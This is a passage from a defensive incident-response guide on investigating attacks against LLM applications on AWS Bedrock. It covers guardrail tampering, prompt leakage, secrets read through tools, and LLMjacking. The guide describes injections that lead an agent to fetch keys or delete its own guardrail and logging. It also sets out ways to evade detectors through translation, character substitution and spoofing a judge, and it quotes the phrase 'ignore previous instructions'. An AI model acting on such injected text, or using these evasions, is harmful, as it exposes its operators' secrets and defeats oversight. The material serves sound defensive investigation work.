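| Caller | An administrator or deployment role that normally makes this change | A root account, or the application's own role |
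| Source address | The office network or the usual build system | A hosting company the caller has never used |
| Region | A region where the organisation runs the application | A region the organisation does not use |
| Time | A planned release | A few minutes after an unusual sign-in |
| Change ticket | Approved beforehand and describing the same edit | Missing, or opened afterwards |
| Deployment pipeline | A matching run and a reviewed code change | A manual edit to a setting that the pipeline manages |
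| First use | A new administrator or a newly installed tool | An old account that has never touched guardrails before |

The type of credential can reveal as much as the caller's name. Bedrock API keys are meant for software that calls models. If someone uses one to delete a guardrail or disable logging, the key has probably been stolen or badly misused, according to a detection rule on detection.fyi. CloudTrail identifies calls made with these keys by the field callWithBearerToken. The rule also covers refused attempts, which can reveal an intruder who failed to change anything.

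Alert exceptions for automation tools can hide an attack. Elastic excludes guardrail changes from its alerts if the client name includes "Terraform", a common tool for managing cloud settings from code. This avoids many false alarms, but the calling software supplies its own client name, so an attacker can fake the name or use Terraform itself. In the intrusion that Nuth describes, the attacker uploaded a Terraform script that would have created a backdoor. A reviewer should match each change to a pipeline run instead of trusting the client name.

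"First use" depends on how far back the search goes. Elastic's rule for agents compares each caller's activity with the previous seven days, so an engineer returning from a two-week holiday could trigger it. An attacker using a stolen deployment role would not trigger it if that role changes agents every day. During an investigation, it makes sense to search back through all the logs the team has.

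A change ticket that says "update recruiting agent" doesn't justify adding a tool that sends email outside the company. The reviewer should compare the approved edit with the recorded one and ask the named engineer about it, preferably by phone or in person in case an attacker controls the engineer's account.

### Prompts stored in a database

Many developers keep system prompts as rows in the application's database so that staff can edit them without releasing new code. Anyone who can write to that database can change the model's behaviour. CloudTrail records requests to AWS, but not an ordinary update to a database row, so a reviewer who relies on it may conclude that nobody changed the prompt.

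A disclosure about the consulting firm McKinsey in March 2026 made this risk widely known. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the security start-up CodeWall reports that it pointed an autonomous agent at Lilli, the assistant McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. The agent found 22 endpoints that required no sign-in. One had a SQL injection flaw, so text in a web request could become part of a database command. CodeWall says this gave the agent read and write access to the production database within two hours.

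CodeWall said that database contained Lilli's system prompts. It also reported finding 95 model configurations, but did not report changing any prompts. It argued that an attacker could have used a single request to rewrite the prompts so that Lilli gave distorted financial advice, put confidential information into its answers or followed instructions hidden in documents.

CodeWall notified McKinsey on 1 March and published its account on 9 March. Two days later, McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and that the firm had fixed it within hours. An investigation supported by an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised third party had accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey did not mention the system prompts, so the public record does not settle whether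 anyone read them.

The flaw is better established than the scale of the access. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, notes that CodeWall did not publish the exact requests, so outsiders cannot confirm each step or row count. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026) adds that CodeWall blurred the difference between data the agent could reach, data it accessed and data that left the system. For example, CodeWall's figure of 46.5 million chat messages might be a count of database rows rather than of messages the agent retrieved. Similarly, write access to the prompts shows only that someone could have changed them. Confirming a change requires a record of the update or an altered text.

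CodeWall also claimed that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* calls this too absolute, because some organisations audit their databases and keep a version history of prompts. Even then, the database log may show only the application's service account, because the application runs every query under it. To trace the change's source, the reviewer would need to match it with a web request made at the same time.

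### Comparing the live configuration with an approved copy

The most reliable way to find a change that isn't in the audit log is to compare the current settings with a known-good version. This will reveal an altered prompt whether someone used the Bedrock console, updated a database row or edited a file on a server, even if the change is so old that its log entry has expired.

1. Find an approved copy from before the earliest suspicious event, usually in the code repository.
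2. Export the live system prompt, guardrails, model settings, tools, data sources and logging settings.
3. Put both copies in the same format, including the order of fields and the spacing.
4. Hash each part separately and compare the results.
5. Where two hashes differ, compare the text line by line.

On Bedrock, the export should include the version that each alias points to and the code of any Lambda function behind a tool. The team should note which account it used for the exports and when, because they will appear in CloudTrail as reads and another reviewer may mistake them for reconnaissance.

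A comparison shows what changed, but not who changed it or when. The invocation log can often help date the change, because the prompts it holds may include the system prompt. The reviewer hashes the fixed part of the system prompt in each request, leaving out details such as the user's name and today's date. The change must have reached the model between the last request with the approved hash and the first with a different one. The hashes can also reveal that someone altered the prompt on Tuesday and restored it on Wednesday, which a comparison on Friday would miss.

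Some differences will be innocent. For example, an engineer may have fixed an urgent problem in the live system and forgotten to update the repository. A match doesn't rule out tampering, since an attacker with access to the repository could have changed the approved copy and let the pipeline deploy it. The team should review later edits to the repository and store its reference hashes somewhere the application cannot write.

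Before restoring the approved version, the team should save the altered one. Its wording may be the best evidence of what the attacker wanted.

### Which came first, the change or the injection?

An intruder can change the configuration to help a later injection succeed. For example, someone with a stolen administrator key might remove the recruiting agent's guardrail on Monday and submit a CV with hidden instructions on Tuesday. The change would appear in the logs before the first hostile text, under the stolen identity. The injection might have failed with the guardrail in place. Blocking the CV would not remove the intruder's administrator access, which is the more serious problem.

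An injection can also cause the change, but only if a tool has more permissions than its job needs. In AWS's example, an application's role has full access to Amazon's email service, so an attacker can send spam through a prompt. If the role could also manage Bedrock, hidden text in a CV might get the agent to delete its own guardrail or disable its logging. The change would come after the hostile text, usually within seconds of a tool call, with the application's own role as the caller.

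The role's name does not prove that the application made the call, because an injection may have exposed the role's temporary credentials to an outsider. Calls made with stolen credentials appear in CloudTrail under the agent's normal identity, so a rule described on detection.fyi for Bedrock's AgentCore looks for calls to services the agent has never used before. An unfamiliar internet address in the source address field, where the AI service's name normally appears, also suggests that someone copied the credentials and used them elsewhere. In that case, disabling the agent's tools will not stop further changes.

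## Did anyone ask for prompts, settings or secrets through the model or its tools?

Someone with no access to the management interface can still try to get much of the same information by asking the model to repeat its system prompt or to fetch a password with one of its tools. A request in the log proves only that someone tried. The secret was exposed if it appears in a response or if a tool succeeded in reading it.

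| Request | Log that shows it | Fields to read | Evidence of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question asking for the system prompt, tool descriptions or keys | Invocation log | User, conversation, prompt, response | Text from the real system prompt, or a real key, in the response |
| A tool call that reads a secret store | Tool log and audit log | Tool arguments, caller, secret's name, error code | A successful read in the audit log |
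| A tool call that reads environment variables or cloud instance credentials | Tool log | Code or web address, output | The values in the tool's output |
| Retrieval of a document the task did not need | Retrieval or file-access log | User's request, document names, sensitivity labels | The document's text in the prompt or the response |

### Questions to the model

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) divides requests for the system prompt into explicit and implicit ones. Explicit requests ask the model to print its instructions or hidden rules, while implicit requests get it to quote them during another task, such as completing a template or explaining its rules in detail. Searching logs for the words "system prompt" will miss many implicit requests.

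A model that was asked for a secret may have revealed it, even if its system prompt forbade this. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a secret code in the system prompts of 363 models and instructed the models never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher extracted the code from 296 of them. A model was counted if it disclosed the code once, so the result does not show how often a single request succeeds.

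A response that looks like a system prompt may be made up. The reviewer should compare it with the system prompt in use at the time and look for distinctive phrases, because the response may contain only part of the prompt or a reworded version. An attacker can also collect the prompt in pieces, so it helps to read all the responses in a conversation together.

The harm from a leaked prompt depends on what it contained. A leaked instruction to discuss only the company's products does little damage compared with a leaked API key. Leaked tool descriptions can help an attacker plan the next step. If later messages use exact tool names that ordinary users never see, the sender may have learned them from a leak.

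### Secrets read by tools

A secret store is a service that holds passwords and keys for applications to fetch when they need them. In AWS Secrets Manager, a read appears in CloudTrail as GetSecretValue, or as BatchGetSecretValue if the caller used the operation that can return several secrets at once. The GetSecretValue entry gives the caller, time, source address and name of the secret, but not its value. If the entry has no error code, the read succeeded. ListSecrets returns names and descriptions without the values, so a call to it is a sign that the caller was exploring which secrets exist, not that any were exposed. Azure Key Vault and Google Cloud's Secret Manager record comparable reads as SecretGet and AccessSecretVersion, but customers have to turn on those logs.

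Applications read secrets all day for legitimate reasons, so the number of reads is weak evidence. More useful signs are an identity reading a secret for the first time, or reading one mid-conversation when it normally does so only at start-up. The secret store's log can also miss an exposure. If the application fetched a key at start-up and kept it in memory, a tool can later show the key to the model without creating a new entry.

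Many programs receive their keys as environment variables, settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Reading one normally leaves no log entry of its own, so the best evidence of a read is the code-execution tool's log, if it includes both the code and its output. OWASP blames both the injection and insufficient sandboxing (isolation of the code) for the MathGPT case, which exposed an API key.

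A cloud server can also request temporary credentials from its metadata service. On AWS, that request usually goes to 169.254.169.254 and doesn't appear in CloudTrail or the network flow logs. The reviewer should search the tool arguments for that address, then check CloudTrail for later calls that used the server's role from outside that server.

When a tool returns a secret, the application usually adds it to the next prompt. The invocation log and any forensic copies of it may then contain the secret. The team should restrict access to these records even if the user never saw the secret.

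### Documents the task did not need

If a recruiter asks for a score on one CV and the application also fetches a salary table, the retrieval log should list both files. Some requests are suspicious from their wording alone, such as Microsoft's examples of asking an assistant to list all the salaries in a file or print every row of a dataset.

Stray documents are common in retrieval results because many search systems return the closest matches even when none is relevant. The reviewer should compare the retrieved documents with those returned by other requests for the same task. A single odd file is weak evidence, but it is harder to explain dozens of confidential files on unrelated subjects as poor search matches when one user obtains them all.

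A file name in the retrieval log shows that the application fetched the document. The reviewer needs to find the document's text in the assembled prompt to establish that the model received it, and in the response to establish that the user did. The user's permissions also matter, because someone who could already open a salary table, for example, has learned nothing new if the assistant reveals its contents.

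If the retrieved text looks out of place, Sobolik's *Best practices for monitoring LLM prompt injection attacks to protect sensitive data* recommends checking the vector database's audit log to see how the text got there.

### Methods for searching the invocation log

A busy application may record thousands of prompts a day, so reviewers need software to choose which ones to read. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) compared the common detection methods on 11,000 prompts that had extracted the system prompt from a document assistant running OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. It also tested them on 1,000 harmless prompts to count false alarms.

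| Method | How it works | Attacks found | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases | Matches stock wording, such as "ignore previous instructions" | 33% | 0% |
| Similarity | Compares the prompt's meaning with a collection of known attacks | 88% | 0.7% |
| Classifier | Uses a small model trained to separate attacks from harmless text | 99% | 5% |
| Model as judge | Asks a general model, here GPT-4o, to score the prompt | 87% | 2% |
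| Planted marker | Searches responses for a random string placed in the system prompt | 0–1% | Not reported |

These figures overstate how well similarity search and the judge perform, because Gakh and Bahsi chose the alarm thresholds using the same prompts. They also got a GPT-4o judge to score a malicious prompt as harmless by adding text that imitated the judge's instructions.

The planted markers failed in their default position, at the start of the system prompt. When the researchers told the model to include the marker whenever someone asked for its instructions, the method detected 41% to 94% of attacks, depending on the type. In that version, a marker shows that someone asked for the prompt, but not necessarily that the model revealed it. With an ordinary marker, a match in a response is strong evidence of a leak, but finding no match proves little about whether the prompt leaked.

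Markers can also go in documents. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's output for marker strings as the model writes it. The system checks overlapping stretches of text so that it doesn't miss a marker split between two stretches.

The team can also scan responses and tool outputs for text that matches the format of a secret. Many keys have a recognisable format, such as AWS access key identifiers, which usually begin with AKIA or ASIA. This scan works however the attacker phrased the request, but it misses encoded secrets and passwords with no fixed format. It also flags the sample keys in software documentation. If the team is looking for one particular key, it should search for only a short fragment of it, because the log system may save the search.

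### Why published error rates may not apply

Protect AI's classifier, from the comparison above, did much worse in later tests. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found that it caught 86% of attacks in a general test set and flagged 22% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, many of them about security.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested the Protect AI classifier on tool outputs, the text that an agent receives when it searches a calendar or looks up a payment. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, first with clean data and then with planted attacks. The classifier flagged 30% of the clean outputs. When Liu raised the threshold so that only 1% of harmless outputs caused an alarm, the classifier caught 0.5% of the injections.

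Liu concludes that detectors work best on text in the same form as their training data. Horizon-Labs, another of the fifteen detectors tested, was trained on agent-style inputs. It caught 82% of injections in these tasks and 100% in a second set about customer service, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. PIGuard, a detector that had done well on a popular benchmark, gave the harmless message "Password updated" the highest possible injection score.

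Detectors also make many errors on long documents. *LongPIBench* (2026) includes a résumé-screening test of nine detectors, similar to the recruiting example. Three flagged nearly every harmless résumé, and two missed every attack. The other four either missed more than 40% of attacks or raised false alarms on at least 35% of harmless résumés.

Stronger general models help detect injections, but they also raise false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of web pages built to differ only in whether they contained an injection. Most of the injections came from real websites. When given the pages' HTML, GPT-6 Astra caught roughly 97% of attacks and flagged 14% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 caught roughly 80% and flagged 4%.

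Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a log holds 100,000 tool outputs, of which 20 contain injections. A detector that catches 82% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate would find about 16 of them and flag about 1,000 harmless outputs. Chen and colleagues had this problem when collecting their data. Automatic filters picked out about 1.1 million distinct pages that a browser agent had visited, but three models then checked those pages more closely and classified only 5.3% as containing an instruction meant to redirect the agent.

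A detector's score can help the team decide what to read first, but it is a poor estimate of the number of attacks. Before relying on a detector, the team should run it on a sample of the application's harmless traffic. In an urgent investigation, it is usually quicker to start with secrets that were successfully read or that appeared in responses, then work back to the prompts.

### Rewording, encoding and other languages

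Attackers can easily avoid fixed phrases. In tests by Gakh and Bahsi, one set of rules missed prompts that used "disobey" instead of a more familiar word. Shire and Kim tested keyword rules that found only 3.5% of attacks but flagged 23% of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks.

Similarity search handles paraphrase better but can fail on altered spelling. When Gakh and Bahsi replaced letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, one tool's detection rate fell from 86% to 56%. Adding altered examples to another tool's collection of known attacks raised its detection rate on such prompts from 72% to nearly 100%. Reviewers should convert unusual characters to ordinary letters before searching. They should also decode any hexadecimal text (data written with the digits 0–9 and letters A–F), which Sobolik lists as a possible sign of an attack.

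Translation is a common way around English-language filters. Serpa and colleagues made 300 successful extractions, 170 of which involved a language other than English, most often French. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) tested detectors on attempts to get around models' safety rules. Most specialised detectors did well in English but much worse in languages with little training data, while judges based on GPT and Claude models were more consistent. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) proposes comparing requests by meaning across languages, so that a French request can match a known English attack.

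Searching for text in a different language from the rest of the page can help a reviewer find injections without knowing their wording. In Chen and colleagues' data, 24% of injections shared no language with the page around them, and most of these were English instructions on pages in another language.

An attacker can also spread a request over several messages, each of which looks harmless. Nayan and colleagues tested two detectors that check prompts one at a time. On one family of attacks, these detectors found about 35% and 71% of the malicious messages. Their own method, which links similar questions within a session, found between 94% and 99.5%. However, it checks prompts individually until it has about 30 related questions, and it cannot connect sessions from different accounts. The tests were only in English. For a short conversation, the best check is to read the whole exchange.

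### A summarising assistant reads a payment key

Microsoft describes a scenario in which a finance analyst asks an AI tool to summarise a news article from a link that has hidden instructions after a # sign. The tool puts the whole link into its prompt and produces a slanted summary. Browsers do not send the part of a link after the # sign to the website, so the website's log will not contain the instructions.

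Suppose the assistant can also read the company's configuration values, and its service identity reads a payment key it has never read before. With three records, an investigator can treat this read as a finding rather than just an anomaly.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation log, 10:14:02 | The analyst's request for a summary, the hidden instruction, and a response asking a tool to fetch the payment key | The application may have refused to run the tool |
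| Tool log, 10:14:03 | The same trace identifier, the key's name as an argument, and a result of "success" | "Success" may mean only that the tool ran |
| Audit log, 10:14:03 | GetSecretValue for that key by the assistant's identity, with no error code and no earlier read in 90 days | A new release may need the key |

The records show that the model requested the key, the application ran the request and the read succeeded. The analyst had asked only for a summary, so the task doesn't explain the read. If the analyst had instead asked the model out of curiosity whether it knew any payment keys, and it had refused to answer, only the invocation log would have an entry.

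CloudTrail entries do not include the application's trace ID. If the tool saved the request ID that AWS returned, the reviewer can match the tool's log entry to the CloudTrail entry exactly. Otherwise, the reviewer has to match them by time, identity and key name.

The records do not yet show that the key left the company. To find out whether it did, the reviewer should check the assistant's final response, any later tool calls that sent data outside the company, and the payment provider's log for unfamiliar use of the key. If invocation logging was off, the audit entry still proves that the assistant's identity read the key, but the reviewer will need other records, such as the release history, to find out why.

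### Innocent explanations

Many people ask chatbots for their instructions out of curiosity or to find out why the chatbot refused to help. They usually ask once or twice from their own account and then stop. Those reasons don't adequately explain why someone would reword the question twenty times, switch languages and then ask for a key by name.

Security testers make the same requests as attackers, so the reviewer should ask for the test plan and compare its accounts, source addresses and dates with the log. A request outside the agreed period or scope may come from a real attacker.

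Developers sometimes ask a live application to print its prompt while debugging. A new feature can also cause a first read of a secret. For example, if the summarising assistant had just been given the ability to pay invoices, it would need to read the payment key. That read would be likely to follow a release and occur at start-up or during a payment, whereas the suspicious read followed a request to summarise an article.

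Documents about prompt injection can cause false alarms here, as they did in Google's web scan. A security engineer's CV, for example, might quote an attack from past work. Shire and Kim's most accurate classifier flagged 31% of the harmless prompts about security and related topics that they took from public datasets. The reviewer should check whether the passage is a quotation or an instruction to the model, and whether the model did anything the user had not requested.

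If an employee's question brought up a working key, the company still needs to replace it even if the employee was only curious, because the key is now in the chat history and probably in the invocation log.

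## What do failed access attempts reveal?

When a request for a secret, a model or a tool fails, the type of error often shows how far the caller got. A caller with an invented key fails at sign-in, while one with a stolen key may reach the model and fail only because the request contains a mistake. Investigators should therefore sort failures by type before counting them.

| Failure | Typical record | What it suggests about the caller | Common innocent cause |
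|---|---|---|---|
| Failed sign-in | Web status code 401 | No valid credential | An expired access token |
| Missing permission | 403, AccessDenied | A known identity without the right to do this | A new role whose permissions are not ready |
| Invalid request | 400, ValidationException | Often, an identity that could have used the model | A setting meant for a different model |
| Rate limit | 429, ThrottlingException | Working access, by this caller or someone sharing the same quota | A busy day, or a program that retries too fast |
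| Blocked prompt or response | Guardrail record, often with no error code | Access to the application, and text that the filter rejected | Harmless text that resembles an attack |
| Failed tool call | Error in the tool or gateway log | A model that requested something it could not do | An outage or a wrong argument |

### Why an invalid request can be worse than a denial

A cloud service typically checks who is calling, then whether that caller has permission, then whether the request is valid. On Amazon Bedrock, AccessDenied means the credentials did not give the caller access to the model, although the same key may still work for other services. ValidationException means the contents of the request were invalid, and Bedrock has usually accepted the credentials before it returns this error. A stolen key that has produced only ValidationException errors may therefore be ready to use.

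Other services may check a request's format before they check permission. A team can test this by sending a harmless malformed request from a test account that has no permission. If the service returns a validation error, then validation errors of that kind are not evidence of access.

A search for error codes may miss blocked prompts. On Bedrock it will, because a guardrail that intervenes returns a replacement message as an ordinary response. Evidence of the intervention is in the invocation log or, as AWS explains, in CloudTrail if the customer has turned on data events for guardrails.

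A tool call may fail because the gateway rejects the request or because the tool runs and reports an error. In AWS's sample entry for a call that its AgentCore gateway rejected, the status code is 401, the message is "Invalid Bearer token" and the account is "anonymous". This leaves the reviewer with little more than a network address and the name of the client software. The sample entry for a successful call also lists the account as anonymous, but it includes an identifier from the caller's access token and a separate field called isError. Reviewers should check that field as well as the status code, because a tool can fail even when the gateway returns the success code 200.

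### Stolen access to models, 2024 to 2026

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, May 2024) describes an attack that relied on these differences between errors. The attackers broke into a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and stole cloud credentials. They apparently meant to sell access to language models while the account's owner paid the bill. Sysdig, the security company that investigated, named this kind of theft LLMjacking.

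The attackers had a script that could test credentials for ten AI services, including Bedrock, Azure and OpenAI, without running any real prompts. On Bedrock, they asked a Claude model for a response with an invalid length of -1 tokens. They got a ValidationException error, which meant that the credentials worked and that the account had the model enabled. An AccessDenied error would have meant that the credentials could not use the model. The CloudTrail entry recorded the caller, address and model, and a message that the length had to be between 1 and 1,000,000.

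The attackers also checked whether Bedrock was saving prompts. Brucato found signs of a program called OAI Reverse Proxy, which lets many people use a pool of credentials without seeing them. According to the project, the program does not use AWS keys that have logging enabled. An account with logging off is therefore more attractive to such intruders, as well as harder to investigate afterwards.

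Brucato's worst-case estimate of the cost is over $46,000 a day. It assumes that attackers run 500,000 text tokens a minute through Claude 2 in each of four regions, at an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens. That comes to $8 a minute per region, or $46,080 a day in total. Reaching the quota would also stop the victim from using the models, so the rate-limit errors in the logs might come from the victim's own application.

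By September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimated that attacks could cost more than $100,000 a day with newer models such as Claude 3 Opus. Attackers had begun to enable models themselves, and some deleted the logging configuration instead of avoiding accounts that had one. Their attempts to enable models left validation errors because they submitted the use-case request without its form data.

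In 2025 the security company Entro published working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit to see who would use them. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reported that the first attempts came after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes in the fastest case. One intruder tried to look up how much the account was spending. Another used a web browser to make nine successful checks of which models were available. Entro had blocked the keys from running models, and hundreds of attempts to do so failed. The successful checks came before those failures, so a reviewer who searched only for errors would have dated the start of the intrusion too late.

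A reviewer who reads only the early denials in a log can wrongly conclude that the defences held, as a case from May 2026 shows. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, described a campaign that sent nearly 200,000 API requests in two minutes. According to *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026), the attacker had a long-term access key but at first could not reach the models. The attacker then obtained temporary credentials, raised their permissions and used the administrative console to meet the remaining requirements, which, according to SiliconANGLE, included a use-case form. The requests continued at full speed until throttling limited them.

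Other thefts involve no failed sign-in. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacker who ran a hacking tool on someone else's Ollama server. Ollama is a program for running models on an organisation's own computers, and it requires no credentials by default. Researchers have counted about 175,000 such servers open to the internet. Clark expects their owners to notice heavy computing use and an open network port, but not the attack itself.

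### The month when failures looked like successes

For about a month in 2024, CloudTrail recorded some failed Bedrock calls as if they had succeeded. *Bedrock Slip* (Brucato, 2024) reported that Sysdig's last normal entry for an InvokeModel call with a ValidationException was dated 8 July. After that, callers still received the error, but the CloudTrail entry had no error code or message. Sysdig noticed the problem on 16 July and told AWS the next day. AWS confirmed it on 22 July and announced a fix on 9 August. The fault did not expose customer data.

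In logs from those weeks, a missing error code does not prove that a request succeeded. A misconfigured application would look like a heavy user of models, and an intruder's test calls would look like real use. Sysdig counted 61,000 Bedrock requests from attackers in three hours on 11 July 2024, during the fault. CloudTrail alone could not have shown how many were invalid. If invocation logging was on, the reviewer can check those logs for responses.

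Since the fix, CloudTrail entries for failed calls to Bedrock's ordinary endpoint again include errorCode and errorMessage. A few invalid requests still leave no entry. For Converse, a newer way of calling Bedrock models, AWS's software checks some settings on the caller's computer and does not send the request if one is wrong. Bedrock engineers told Sysdig that this was intentional. Brucato explains that it does not help an intruder test a stolen key, because the caller gets the same error whether or not the key has permission.

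AWS records model calls to the bedrock-mantle endpoint under the event name CreateInference, so a search for failed InvokeModel or Converse calls won't find them.

### What current detection rules miss

Security companies publish ready-made searches for these errors. Most look for one type of error on one type of call, so an intruder who causes a different error may not trigger an alert.

Two rules detect invalid requests. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Validation Exception Errors by a Single User* raises an alert when one user causes more than three ValidationException errors in a minute, so it would miss slower tests or a single test of each stolen key. It also reads the invocation log, so it cannot work in accounts without one, which OAI Reverse Proxy prefers. Datadog's *AWS Bedrock Enumeration via ValidationException* avoids that problem by reading CloudTrail, but it looks only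 for error messages that mention max_tokens_to_sample, the setting that attackers used in 2024. It would miss an invalid value in any other setting.

Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Invoke Model Access Denied* reports even a single denied model call. It covers only InvokeModel, so it misses denied calls to Converse, which attackers began using within 30 days of its launch. Splunk supplies the rule switched off, so a team has to check whether anyone turned it on before relying on the absence of alerts. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Attempts to use Denied Models* requires more than three denials for the same user and model, so an intruder who tried ten models once each would not trigger it.

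Splunk's *AWS Bedrock High Number List Foundation Model Failures* covers an earlier step, when the caller is looking for available models. It triggers only after more than nine denied calls to ListFoundationModels. It would have missed the intruder who checked Entro's account nine times, because that intruder used a different call and succeeded each time.

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Unauthorized Foundation Model Access Attempt* covers three calls that enable models, but only when AWS denies them, so it would not match the validation errors that Sysdig saw on one of those calls. Elastic gives these alerts a low risk score of 21, but its follow-up instructions are good. They tell the reviewer to check whether the same identity later succeeded and then used a model.

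Another rule, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*, detects successful requests instead of failures. It triggers when someone uses a long-term key to list the available models and then call one within 15 minutes. Most production applications use short-lived credentials, so this is unusual, and Elastic gives it a risk score of 73. The rule misses intruders who wait longer or who switch to temporary credentials, as the attacker in CrowdStrike's case did.

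Rules based on content filters have very different thresholds. The sample rule in OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) requires more than 50 failed checks from one address in ten minutes, while a sample from Microsoft requires three prompt injection attempts from a similar address in the same period. Elastic's *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected* counts by user and requires more than five blocks.

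OWASP's threshold is suited to catching an automated tool that sends hundreds of variations, but it would miss a person who rewords a prompt by hand or an attack spread over many IP addresses. It could also raise a false alarm in a large office that shares one IP address. A lower threshold catches more manual attempts but also flags more employees who keep rephrasing a harmless question. None of these rules can count an injection that the filter fails to recognise, and hidden text in a CV may need only one attempt.

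### Failed calls as an early warning

Published cases support David C's advice to treat failed tool and API calls as a sign that an attack is being prepared, but mainly where the attacker has stolen credentials. The attacker in CrowdStrike's case met a refusal before getting through. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that Sysdig observed in November 2025. SecurityBuzz's *Eight Minutes to Admin* reports that this intruder failed five times to launch a powerful cloud server before choosing a smaller one.

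For prompt injection, the advice is sensible but covers fewer cases. If the model does not follow the hostile text, it makes no tool call that could fail. An attacker can also refine hidden text using their own account on the same product, and the victim's log then contains only the finished version. An injection that stays within the application's permissions may cause no errors.

Failed tool calls are still worth an alert, especially in an application with few tools and narrow permissions. The recruiting agent, for example, should rarely request anything beyond CVs and interview invitations. The team needs to know how often its calls fail in normal use before judging whether a new failure is unusual.

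### Patterns that matter more than counts

A job with an expired key can fail thousands of times overnight without any attack. A single refused attempt by the recruiting agent to create a user account deserves more attention, because its work never requires one. So does a service identity that is suddenly used from a web browser, as some of Entro's leaked keys were. The reviewer should compare the action with the identity's full history, including successful calls.

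If an access attempt fails and a later one succeeds, the reviewer should find out what changed in between. An administrator may have approved a request for access, or the caller may have raised their own permissions. The intruder may also have switched credentials, so a search under one key can miss the later success. Also searching for the same network address, client software and model can help.

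A failed access attempt just after the application reads untrusted content can connect an injection to an action. Suppose the recruiting agent opens a CV and, four seconds later, tries to open a payroll folder that it has no permission to read. It then tries to call a contact-export tool that does not exist. The CV may contain instructions from someone who was guessing at the agent's permissions and tools.

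The timing alone is weak evidence because this agent reads a CV in almost every task, so nearly all its failures follow untrusted content. The reviewer should check whether the agent makes similar requests after reading other CVs, and whether this CV mentions payroll or contacts. If the same failures occur with dozens of unrelated candidates, a software fault is more likely.

### Expired keys, faulty deployments and agents that guess

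An expired key usually produces the same failed call at regular intervals, from the usual address, starting at expiry. The failures stop when someone renews the key. A stolen key can leave a similar pattern after the team revokes it, because the intruder's script may keep trying. The source address and client software should help distinguish the two.

Failures from a faulty deployment tend to start with a release and affect many users at once. Elastic notes that a deployment pipeline may run before its permissions are in place, which causes a short series of denials followed by success. CrowdStrike's case has the same sequence, so the reviewer should check who granted the permission and whether it was part of the planned release. Changing models can also cause validation errors because, according to Elastic, a setting for one model may not exist for another. Datadog says many identical errors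 from a known application may indicate misconfiguration, but still advises looking for successful calls in the same period.

An agent may also guess wrong, requesting a tool that doesn't exist or supplying the wrong argument, then read the error message and try again. Such guesses usually stay close to the task. For example, a recruiting agent might request "read_cv" when the tool is called "get_document", then correct itself a second later. If the same agent requests the payroll folder, that is harder to explain as a wrong guess.

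Attackers' AI agents make mistakes too. Techzine reports that in the November 2025 intrusion, the attacker tried to assume roles in cloud accounts that did not belong to the victim's organisation. The researchers considered this consistent with AI-generated actions. A senseless request therefore does not prove that a harmless agent made it. To attribute a failed call to the organisation's own agent, the reviewer has to match it to a task that agent was running at the time, preferably by trace identifier.

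## When does a rise in usage point to an attack?

An attacker with a working key or a successful injection may cause no errors, so reviewers also check whether anyone used the application more than usual. A sharp rise is a reason to examine the sessions behind it, but it is weak evidence of an attack on its own, because product launches, software faults and ordinary growth also increase usage.

### What to measure

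The team should keep separate figures for each user, service identity and key, since a company-wide total can hide an attack. If a company uses 50 million text tokens a day, a key whose daily usage jumps from 10,000 to 500,000 raises the total by only about 1%.

| Measure | Attack most likely to raise it |
|---|---|
| Requests | Automated probing, in which a program tries many prompts |
| Input text tokens | An induced loop, in which hostile text keeps an agent calling tools |
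| Output text tokens | Bulk extraction, the copying of data or model answers in quantity |
| Response length | A request that makes the model print a whole document or its system prompt |
| Cost | Resold access, in which an intruder sells the use of a stolen key |
| Tool calls per request | An induced loop, or an injection that adds actions to a task |
| Documents retrieved | Bulk extraction from a knowledge base |
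| New models, regions or hours | Use of a stolen key by someone outside the organisation |

Request counts, text token counts and cost are more useful together. The cost of a request is its input text tokens times the input price, plus its output text tokens times the output price. If cost doubles while text tokens stay level, someone has probably switched to a more expensive model. If text tokens double while the number of requests stays level, the average request is using twice as many tokens.

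CoSAI also treats unusually low text token use as a possible warning sign. A fall to zero may mean that someone has turned off or redirected the log.

Request counts can reveal an attack that error monitoring misses. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), an automated tool attacked an LLM application under several levels of defence. None of its probes returned an error code until the application had a budget or rate limit. Without such a limit, a program can try thousands of prompts and get the normal success code each time.

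### Setting a baseline

Office software is busy on Tuesday mornings and quiet on Sunday nights, so it makes sense to compare each hour with the same hour on the same weekday. Suppose the recruiting application used 900,000 text tokens between 10 and 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. On the nine previous Tuesdays, it used 330, 350, 360, 390, 400, 410, 440, 445 and 480 thousand tokens in that hour.

1. Find the median, or middle value, which is 400,000.
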